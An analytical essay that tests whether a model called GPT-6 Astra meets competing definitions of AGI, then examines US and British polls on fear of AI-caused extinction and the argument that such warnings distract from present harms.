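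Step 4 also sets a lower standard than the original definition, since a system could be strong in several fields and still fail at many of the mental tasks that people do. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, objects to a similar shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The two terms can differ in meaning. OpenAI's charter, for example, reserves "AGI" for systems that outperform people.

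### Can behaviour settle the question?

Feser (2026) points out in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that what intelligence is and how we can tell who has it are separate questions. The philosopher Tim Maudlin used an old thought experiment to separate them in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. In it, a machine looks up its answers in a gigantic table that lists a good reply to anything a person might type. The machine would pass any test conducted by keyboard, but the only intelligence involved would belong to the people who filled in the table. So intelligence can't simply consist of the right behaviour.

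Chen and colleagues could reply that they treat behaviour only as evidence. Maudlin answers that we must weigh such evidence together with everything else we know. Shoppers can recognise real fruit at a glance, but they should look harder if they know someone has been making good imitations. Salvaggio (2026) makes a similar complaint about LLMs in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Engineers build them to produce text that resembles ours, so he considers it circular to test them by that resemblance.

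That is a strong objection to the Turing-test level, where the result is just the judge's impression. It is much weaker against a working program or a computer-checked proof, because neither depends on how human the text sounds. Salvaggio more or less accepts this for code, writing that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. And nobody could fill in the table's entry for an unsolved mathematical problem. Maudlin could still say that an LLM reaches its answers in a way that doesn't deserve the word "intelligence", but then no performance would change his mind, as he acknowledged when another commenter asked him.

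### Goals, bodies, mistakes and slow learning

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections, some in a few sentences. One objection is that LLMs have no goals of their own and start work only when someone gives them a task. Chen and colleagues accept this description but compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when consulted, and conclude that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thought they drew this conclusion too quickly. On one plausible view, a *general* intelligence must be able to form new goals when its situation changes and adapt how it pursues them. The oracle example shows at most that something can be intelligent without goals of its own, which doesn't settle whether it can be general.

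They answer the objection that LLMs have no bodies by arguing that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. They consider the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, noticed that their own definition is anthropocentric, because it measures a system against the tasks humans can do. Their conclusion that AGI doesn't require a body is still common, since most definitions of AGI now leave out physical tasks. But those definitions reflect a convention about how to use the word, which Hawking's case doesn't prove.

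They answer the objection about hallucination, the tendency to state false things confidently, by saying that people also have false memories and biases. A commenter pointed out that a philosophy professor can usually tell you roughly where their knowledge runs out, whereas an LLM's errors are hard to predict. The difference is one of degree, and the models are improving. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 4.2% on an internal hallucination test, where lower is better, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

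The answer to the objection that LLMs learn slowly is the least convincing. Children learn a concept from a few examples, while LLMs need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues say that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who needed a single year. The two are equally good at chess, but the faster learner would probably do better at an unfamiliar game, and coping with the unfamiliar is a large part of what people mean by "general".

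The remaining major objection is that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Mathematicians have since been able to check this prediction.

### The reply and what has happened since

*Nature* also published a short reply, which Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and that companies increasingly train their models on the tests themselves or on similar material. In a medical study they cite, models kept answering correctly when important information was missing, but their answers became unstable after small changes to the questions. Their correct answers may therefore not show that they can diagnose patients from the evidence.

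The reply treats the argument in *Nature* as if it rested mainly on benchmarks such as the Turing test, but Chen and colleagues had written that no single test is definitive and that the evidence accumulates. The objection still has some force, because adding more tests doesn't help much if they all share the same weakness.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that similar outputs can have different causes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, and nobody concluded that they could reason about people. In a more recent experiment, LLMs and human evaluators rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident ratings. This finding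 is more damaging to the case for existing AGI than the pigeon experiment because it shows a difference in behaviour, which Chen and colleagues would have to count as evidence by their own rules.

The third charge is that people have weakened the definition. According to the reply, AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in a wide range of environments, and later writers replaced this with benchmark scores or paid work. But Mark Gubrud's original definition already referred to industrial and military work, and Chen and colleagues start from almost the same definition as Shane Legg. If Chen and colleagues weaken it, they do so by requiring competence in several fields instead of almost all tasks.

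The reply by Quattrociocchi and colleagues is most clearly out of date on mathematics. They wrote that the first LLM proofs of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős mainly showed an ability to search and recombine existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in algebra for three or more dimensions. Terence Tao, whom the reply had cited for its sceptical reading of the Erdős results, wrote that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the counterexample. In October OpenAI released an AI proof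 of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. According to Scott Aaronson's blog, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

The strong form of the parrot objection is wrong because it implies that such things would not happen. The models may still be recombining patterns, but if so, that is enough to produce original mathematics.

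Superhuman performance in one field doesn't show that a model is general, since chess programs are superhuman too. Unlike a chess program, an LLM that proves theorems can also draft a contract. But mathematics is an unusually favourable field because a computer can check a formal proof and a system can discard failed attempts until one works, which few other kinds of work allow.

OpenAI's own scores suggest that progress has been uneven. Astra scored 14.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but only 0.4 points higher on LifeSciBench, a biology test, and 1.9 points higher on an internal test of medicinal chemistry. The tests differ in difficulty and in how much room they leave for improvement, so the comparison is rough. Even so, a general leap in ability should have raised the biology score more.

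Several of the best results also come from other systems. OpenAI announced in the same month that an internal model stronger than Astra had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Astra then formalised and verified the proof. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that abilities spread across several systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them. Astra's own contributions are more modest but still original. It helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, down from the previous best of 240. It also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that nobody had improved in over 80 years.

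**Work.** The reply's economic evidence was weak from the start. It cites 2023 studies of much weaker models for the claim that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job. It also cites a forecast that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but even a capable system might have little economic effect for years because of laws, costs or habit. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, up from its predecessor's 18.1%. So "a small fraction" now looks too low for work done at a computer, though Astra still fails most of the test.

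The premises about reliability and independence have held up best. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that LLMs lack lasting goals, rely on people to set and check their tasks, and are sensitive to how a request is worded. Chen and colleagues concede that LLMs lack lasting goals. On sensitivity to wording, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported in October that independent researchers and benchmark creators thought Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation. The claim that LLMs struggle with long chains of reasoning is harder to defend after the year's proofs, at least in mathematics.

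### A formula nobody can compute

If benchmarks are too narrow, one remedy is to test a system on everything. In their 2007 paper *Universal Intelligence*, which the reply treats as the classic definition, Legg and Marcus Hutter worked out what that would mean. They imagine placing an agent in every possible environment and adding up how well it does:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

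- π (pi) is the agent, which is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
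- Σ (sigma) means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. If the shortest program for an environment is 10 bits long, the agent's reward there is multiplied by 1/1,024. At 20 bits, it is multiplied by about a millionth. A chess program scores almost nothing, because chess is only one environment among infinitely many.

Besides the infinite number of environments, another obstacle to calculating the score is finding K(μ). You need to know that no shorter program simulates μ, so you would have to run all the shorter programs. But some of them never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify which. K also depends on the programming language. Even an exact score would not show whether a system was AGI, because the formula has no pass mark.

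Researchers can still approximate the idea by testing a system in a sample of unfamiliar environments, which is roughly what the ARC-AGI-3 games do.

### Levels, abilities and jobs

Google DeepMind's scale is easier to apply. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English against fluent writers. A "Competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one is in the top 10%, an "Exceptional" one (originally "Virtuoso") is in the top 1%, and a "Superhuman" one is better than everyone. To count as Competent AGI, a system must be Competent at most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

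Legg and his co-authors think that Competent AGI, one level above the chatbots of 2023, best matches many existing definitions of AGI, including Legg's own. The definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional AGI. They expect any good test to require a system to pass a very high percentage of its tasks, but they don't specify the tasks or the exact pass mark, so the scale can't decide a close case.

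*A Definition of AGI* is more specific. It uses a standard psychological theory of human intelligence to divide the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

| Ability, out of 10 | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
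| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These are the newest published scores. GPT-5 gained 30 points in about two years, but none for storing new memories. Training fixes what an LLM knows, and what it picks up in a conversation doesn't normally change the model. A later model with full marks for everything except storing new memories would score 90% and still not be AGI.

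Even a score of 90% might be too high. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a severe deficit in one human faculty usually impairs a person's overall functioning, and that a score for machines should reflect this. A plain average lets excellent mathematics make up for having no memory. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give zero if any one of them were zero. That seems too harsh for a system that people find useful every day, but the difference between the two methods shows how much a percentage depends on what its designers think intelligence is.

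Marcus helped write both *A Definition of AGI* and the *Nature* reply that cites it, so the two don't independently support each other.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work rather than psychology. Morris and colleagues like its focus on what a system can do, but note that some mental abilities have no clear economic value. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that what counts as valuable also depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A change in the law could therefore change whether a machine counts as AGI. The charter also doesn't specify whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues suspect that physical work is excluded, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021.

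Marcus prefers concrete tasks. He and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, chose ten for a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of an unseen film, mastering a new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and converting published proofs into a form a computer can check. Others are far beyond most people, such as writing a Pulitzer-worthy book or making a Nobel-worthy discovery. Marcus and Brundage agreed to count eight out of ten as strong evidence of generality. Such a list is hard to game, but hardly any human could do eight of the tasks, which is the double standard Chen and colleagues complain about.

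### Why Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3, the test on which Greg Brockman praised Astra's score, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach that goal. The nonprofit behind the test had about 500 members of the public play the games and recorded how many actions they needed. A system scores well by finishing the levels without using many more actions than people do.

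According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the two scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows the model the game's state and passes back its moves. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

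If you played an unfamiliar game and forgot your train of thought after every turn, with only a notepad to help, you would do worse than someone who remembered theirs, however clever you were.

The headline scores also used different effort settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% in the standard harness but 98.0% with the adapter. Memory therefore made far more difference than thinking longer. In its announcement, OpenAI gives only the 99.9% score and says in a footnote that it changed two settings to better match real use and did not aim the changes at this test.

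Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. The standard harness compares models on equal terms, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players kept their thoughts between moves. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. That is strong evidence against the view that LLMs can't learn anything unfamiliar.

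It is still evidence about only one kind of game, with fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Before anyone came close to a perfect score, it had said that such a score would not prove AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because of the "general" in the name. He was also confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

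### Astra against each standard

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which supports research on general intelligence, compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests. It found that no test for AGI is generally accepted and that nobody had tried several of the listed tests on Astra. The table combines its findings with the measures above. The verdicts in the last column are judgements about the public evidence.

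| Standard | What it requires | Evidence on Astra | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Conversation that passes for human | AGI Society cites only earlier GPT models | Very probably |
| Expert level in *Nature* | Strong performance in several fields | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4; 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions | Yes |
| Legg and Hutter's formula | High reward across all computable environments | Nobody can calculate it | Unanswerable |
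| DeepMind's Competent AGI | Median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Far above the median in mathematics; no agreed list of tasks | Plausible |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Full marks on ten abilities | No published score; GPT-5 got 0 for memory storage | Not shown, and doubtful |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use; 41.4% on AutomationBench | Not shown |
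| ARC Prize's definition | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | 62.7% or 99.9% on one kind of game | Not shown |
| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | Eight of ten | Formalised a major proof; no full assessment | Not shown |

Astra thus meets the standards that require impressive performance across a range of fields, but nobody has shown that it meets those that require the ability to do nearly everything a person can do. The benchmark percentages in the charter row don't settle whether it meets the charter's standard, because they show the share of tasks the model completed, not how it compares with people who do such work for a living.

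The scores also give little reason to single out Astra. In OpenAI's own results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra on a broad index of intelligence tests (65.7 to 61.2) and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. If breadth of ability makes a system AGI, the case for Fable 5.1 is at least as strong.

### Facts or words?

Some of these disagreements would end if everyone had a complete record of what Astra can and can't do. People would know how much paid work it could do without help, whether its skills survive small changes to a problem, whether its success in mathematics carries over to fields where no computer can check the answer, and how well it retains what it learns.

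Memory is the most important of these factual questions because it could change the conclusion under the strictest definition. OpenAI says that Astra can now keep notes during long coding projects and search its earlier work. *A Definition of AGI* aims to measure memory itself rather than ways of compensating for its absence, so notes might not count. Whether they should count depends partly on what we mean by "AGI", since people also rely on diaries and calendars.

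Other disagreements would remain even with a complete record. Chen and Maudlin could agree about everything Astra does and still disagree about whether the way it does it counts as intelligence. A complete record also wouldn't settle whether AGI needs goals of its own, whether slow learning disqualifies a system, or how many gaps an AGI may have. Walsh could win his bet about the eight-year-old without refuting Chen and colleagues, who never required a system to do everything.

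The argument in *Nature* is therefore sound if AGI is defined modestly, as strong ability in many fields with serious gaps allowed. By that standard, AGI existed before Astra. But the argument starts from a stricter definition, the ability to do almost all the mental tasks a human can, and doesn't establish that LLMs meet it. The stricter definition is also closer to what most people would expect after hearing that AGI has arrived. A score for Astra on all ten abilities would be better evidence of whether LLMs meet it than another record in mathematics.

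## How many people believe AI could end humanity?

About a quarter of American voters think AI is likely to make humanity extinct. Nearly half of American adults say they are concerned that it will, and almost three-quarters are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Pollsters published all three figures between April and September 2026. The figures differ mostly because the pollsters asked different questions, though fear of AI may also have grown over those months.

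### The polls side by side

YouGov, which surveys a panel of volunteers online, has the longest polling record on this question. In April 2023 it asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race (YouGov, 2023), and it was still asking three years later (YouGov, 2026). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the result for late 2024. YouGov also asked registered voters a milder question in August 2023, and *Poll* (2023), a news item from the radio station WIOD, reports the results by party.

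Other pollsters have written their own questions. Yahoo and YouGov asked in October 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents a poll for the online magazine The Argument. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a poll that Public First ran for Politico in the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out later that month.

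| Date | Pollster | Sample (US) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 adults | How worried people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| 20 November 2023 | YouGov | 1,989 adults | Same | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | YouGov, in MarketingProfs | 1,110 adults | Same | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | YouGov | 1,132 adults | Same | 37% |
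| 27–30 June 2025 | YouGov | 1,112 adults | Same | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | YouGov | 1,099 adults | Same | 45% |
| August 2023 | YouGov, in WIOD | Registered voters | Whether AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | Yes: 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | Adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% likely |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | The Argument, in Jain | 3,008 registered voters | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
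| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| 18 September 2026 (publication) | CBS News | Adults | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most are worried |
| 30 September 2026 (publication) | Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults | How concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73%, including 38% very concerned |

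The CBS question is the odd one out, because an AI could harm people without endangering the species.

### Why the figures differ

People can be very concerned about extinction without thinking it likely, just as a patient may be very concerned about an operation with a 1% risk of death. Rethink Priorities, a research group that surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023, pointed out that people may answer YouGov's question according to how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it.

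People can also expect something without being concerned about it. In a second poll that April, YouGov found that 62% of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI, the two figures were close, at 44% and 46%.

The question behind that 44% set no deadline, so the figure may include people who were thinking of the distant future. When Rethink Priorities asked about specific periods in the same month, 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. The answer scale probably lowered these figures too, because people with a slight worry could choose "slightly likely" and so weren't counted.

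Poll respondents also agree more often when a question says "could" instead of "will". In 2023, YouGov found that about three-quarters of voters thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, but fewer than half of adults were concerned that it will end the human race. In 2026, Quinnipiac used even softer wording, asking adults whether they were concerned that future AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, and 73% were. That is close to YouGov's 2023 result for "could". The questions differ because YouGov asked voters what they believed, not what concerned them, but the 73% is still poor evidence that the public had become much more alarmed.

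Polls that ask about likelihood can still get very different results. Yahoo and YouGov got 53%, and The Argument got 27% eight months later. One sample covered all adults and the other only registered voters, but that is unlikely to account for a 26-point gap. Part of the gap may come from the phrase "destroy humanity", which can mean something short of extinction, such as the collapse of civilisation.

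The answer options also matter. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The Express Tribune rounded this up to "about two-thirds", while Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* gave the exact figure. Counting only people who called the risk significant or almost certain would have lowered the headline figure to 37%. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance might well call that a moderate risk, but wouldn't call extinction likely.

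Offering a middle option in a poll can draw people away from the options at either end. Politico let respondents choose between saying that AI was good enough and development should pause, and saying that development should continue. 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, including slowing down, and 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems.

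The lowest figures come from questions that make people choose between dangers. Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, and 4% chose AI, against 42% for nuclear war. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let people pick up to three causes from a list, and 16% included AI. These questions measure how AI ranks against other dangers, so someone who thinks AI is very dangerous but nuclear war is slightly more dangerous would not be among the 4%.

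Two YouGov polls both found 46% of respondents concerned about AI causing human extinction, although they approached the question differently. The first, in April 2023, mentioned machines overtaking human intelligence and "profound risks to society and humanity" before it asked about extinction, and people complained that this would frighten respondents. For the second, YouGov moved the question about pausing AI research, dropped the one about intelligence, placed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. The effects of these changes might have cancelled out, but the result suggests that the first figure was not just a product of the questions before it.

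The answers to the second poll were also inconsistent. While 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general, 46% were concerned about AI causing it and 66% about nuclear weapons causing it. Anyone concerned that AI will end humanity should also be concerned that humanity will end. According to YouGov, people are more likely to say they are concerned when a question names a cause. AI researchers had shown a similar pattern when AI Impacts asked them about losing control of AI.

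### What has changed since 2023

Tracking changes in opinion requires asking the same question repeatedly, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that long-run, comparable data on AI is rare. In YouGov's series, the share of Americans who were concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% by the end of 2024, then returned to 45% in April 2026. The smaller samples have a margin of error of about four points, so the dip is probably real, but the one-point difference between April 2023 and April 2026 is too small to indicate a change. About as many Americans were concerned in 2026 as in 2023, after three more years of warnings that included a bestselling book and a film.

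The recovery in concern about extinction may have had little to do with extinction itself. Between December 2024 and June 2025, as that concern rose, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society also rose, from 34% to 47%, YouGov reported. It was still 46% in April 2026. People who come to dislike AI for any reason may become more willing to agree with negative claims about it.

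YouGov's series can't show the effect of the first warnings because it began in April 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out and just after the pause letter made the news. Pew Research Center (2026) has a longer record on a more general question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since. The extinction warnings of spring 2023 and people's first experience of chatbots may each have contributed to the rise.

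Evidence that concern about AI rose in September 2026 is mixed. YouGov reported a rise in the title of *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But a Quinnipiac University poll found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Both can be right, since a warning about superintelligence may not change how people view the chatbot they use at work. Quinnipiac published its results about a month before the November elections, so none of these polls shows whether concern about extinction lasted until people voted.

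### Who is concerned

The clearest change since 2023 is among liberals, whose concern rose from 42% that year to 61% in September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Among conservatives, it went from 45% to 44%. If liberals make up about three in ten adults, a 19-point rise among them would raise the national figure by only about six points.

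Democrats were already more concerned than Republicans before Coxon resigned. In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, though the question did not single out AI. In the Politico poll that September, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The parties were further apart on AI risks in general, which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called very serious in YouGov's poll of 18–21 September.

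A likely reason is that Democrats came to associate AI with Trump's administration, which promoted AI and dismissed talk of extinction. The timing fits, since Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest, and that attitudes had since shifted along party lines. But none of these pollsters asked people why they had changed their minds, and Democrats might have become more worried for other reasons, such as jobs. Most Trump voters still saw a moderate risk or worse, even though Trump had called such fears a hoax in the middle of Politico's fieldwork.

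Questions that limit how many answers people can choose hide this change or even reverse it. When YouGov asked for up to three likely causes of extinction in August 2025, 18% of Republicans picked AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. Democrats had used their choices on other causes, with 56% choosing climate change and 35% a pandemic, compared with 12% and 19% of Republicans.

Age made a bigger difference than party in 2023. That April, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. People who often used AI tools were more concerned than people who never did (63% compared with 37%), which counts against the idea that people fear AI because they have never tried it. However, young people use AI more, so age may explain some of the difference between users and non-users.

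### A belief that few people act on

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely (25% of all voters) left AI out of their top two. Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, so most of the 6% who prioritised AI must have had other reasons.

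The phrase "don't care" in Jain's headline is too strong, because voters who rank AI third may still care about it. The headline also understates the finding, which was that voters thought extinction was likely, not just that AI "could" end humanity.

Daily worry is also low. In 2023, 72% of adults told Rethink Priorities that they worried little or not at all about the negative effects of AI, including effects on society. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 18% were very concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 63% about misleading deepfakes, 54% about privacy and 45% about jobs. Pew Research Center found that 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

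Jain thinks the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. He compares this to abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right to it would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. The comparison works for job losses, because voters can experience them and then punish politicians. It works less well for extinction, because only a smaller disaster could warn voters beforehand. Some of the 27% may also not hold the belief very firmly. Many people have never thought about AI and extinction before a pollster asks, and answering "likely" has no consequences for them.

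People can support action on AI even if they consider it a low priority. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. In 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause, and support was fairly stable across them: 57% with no arguments, 61% with the pause letter's argument and 60% with arguments from both sides. A politician could therefore expect voters to approve of strict rules on AI, but not expect many of them to vote on that basis.

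Many people also worry about a different danger from the one Coxon warned of. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. So the 73% who are concerned about human survival must include many who are thinking mainly of terrorists, armies or governments.

### Britain

The best evidence from outside the United States is British, and it also suggests that people don't usually think of extinction first when AI comes up. In YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, published in the week of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, 18% of Britons said they thought first of the risk to humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of effects on everyday life, such as jobs. The figures were essentially the same as when YouGov had last asked, although newspapers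 were full of apocalyptic warnings that week.

These figures don't show whether Britons are less worried than Americans, because having something as your first thought is a much stricter test than being concerned about it. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry was also growing in Britain by September 2026, but it covers the impact of AI as a whole.

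### Does the public think AI has caught up with people?

In spring 2026, five months before OpenAI announced the "AGI era", YouGov asked Americans how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people. Only 10% said that it already was, while 44% thought it very or somewhat likely to happen eventually, 27% thought it unlikely and 19% were unsure. In 2023, 67% told Rethink Priorities that it was at least moderately likely, but that poll offered different options, so the lower total of 54% in 2026 doesn't show that people had become more sceptical.

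The claim that AGI already exists usually requires AI only to match people. Gallup (2026) found that Americans increasingly saw AI as comparable to people but not better. YouGov's results suggest that how people think AI compares with professionals depends heavily on the kind of work. YouGov asked about 22 activities, both today and a decade from now, and each person rated a random 15 of them.

| Activity | AI at least equals professionals now | AI will in a decade |
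|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 67% | 64% |
| Creating software | 54% | 55% |
| Conducting scientific research | 43% | 47% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 42% |
| Running a business | 29% | 33% |
| Performing surgery | 27% | 34% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 22% | 25% |

Most people thought AI could match professionals at language and code, but a minority thought so for work that involves responsibility for others. Only 29% thought AI could run a business as well as a professional. Doing that is far easier than building a company worth $1 billion, which is Jensen Huang's test.

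The forecasts for 2036 are more surprising, because apart from driving and surgery they hardly differ from the ratings for the present. The extinction argument depends on AI going far beyond human level. In the same poll, 45% were concerned that AI will end the human race, but only 33% expected it to run a business as well as a person within ten years. Some of the 45% may be thinking of a more distant future or of people misusing weaker systems. But many of them can't have been persuaded by the argument that Coxon and his colleagues find convincing.

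## What do extinction warnings do to the people who hear them?

Reading about extinction makes people rate AI as more dangerous, at least while they are taking the survey. In the main experiments, it did not consistently make them less concerned about harms AI is already causing, the effect critics had feared. Extinction warnings seem to be a poor way to get people to sign petitions or contact politicians. Some commentators blame the warnings for anxiety and for an attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in April 2026, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

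### The distraction objection

In June 2023, the month after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). They thought talk of doomsday was feeding a race between nations and letting a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

Others also complained that extinction warnings distract from current problems. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, called the extinction claim a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy. Melanie Mitchell told *El País* in 2024 that the "dramatic idea" of existential threats takes the focus away from what matters now. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive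 at Meta, also wanted the focus on current problems, so the objection came from inside the industry too. A House of Lords committee in Britain said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put the objection into the form of an argument:

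1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

They question both premises. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the alarm. Even if the alarm attracted money, some of that money could go towards fixing present problems. Risto Uuk, one of the team, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, but these points don't depend on who makes them.

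The argument also conflates several kinds of attention. A newspaper reader can easily worry about deepfakes and extinction on the same day, but a parliamentary committee with time for one bill will find it harder to deal with both.

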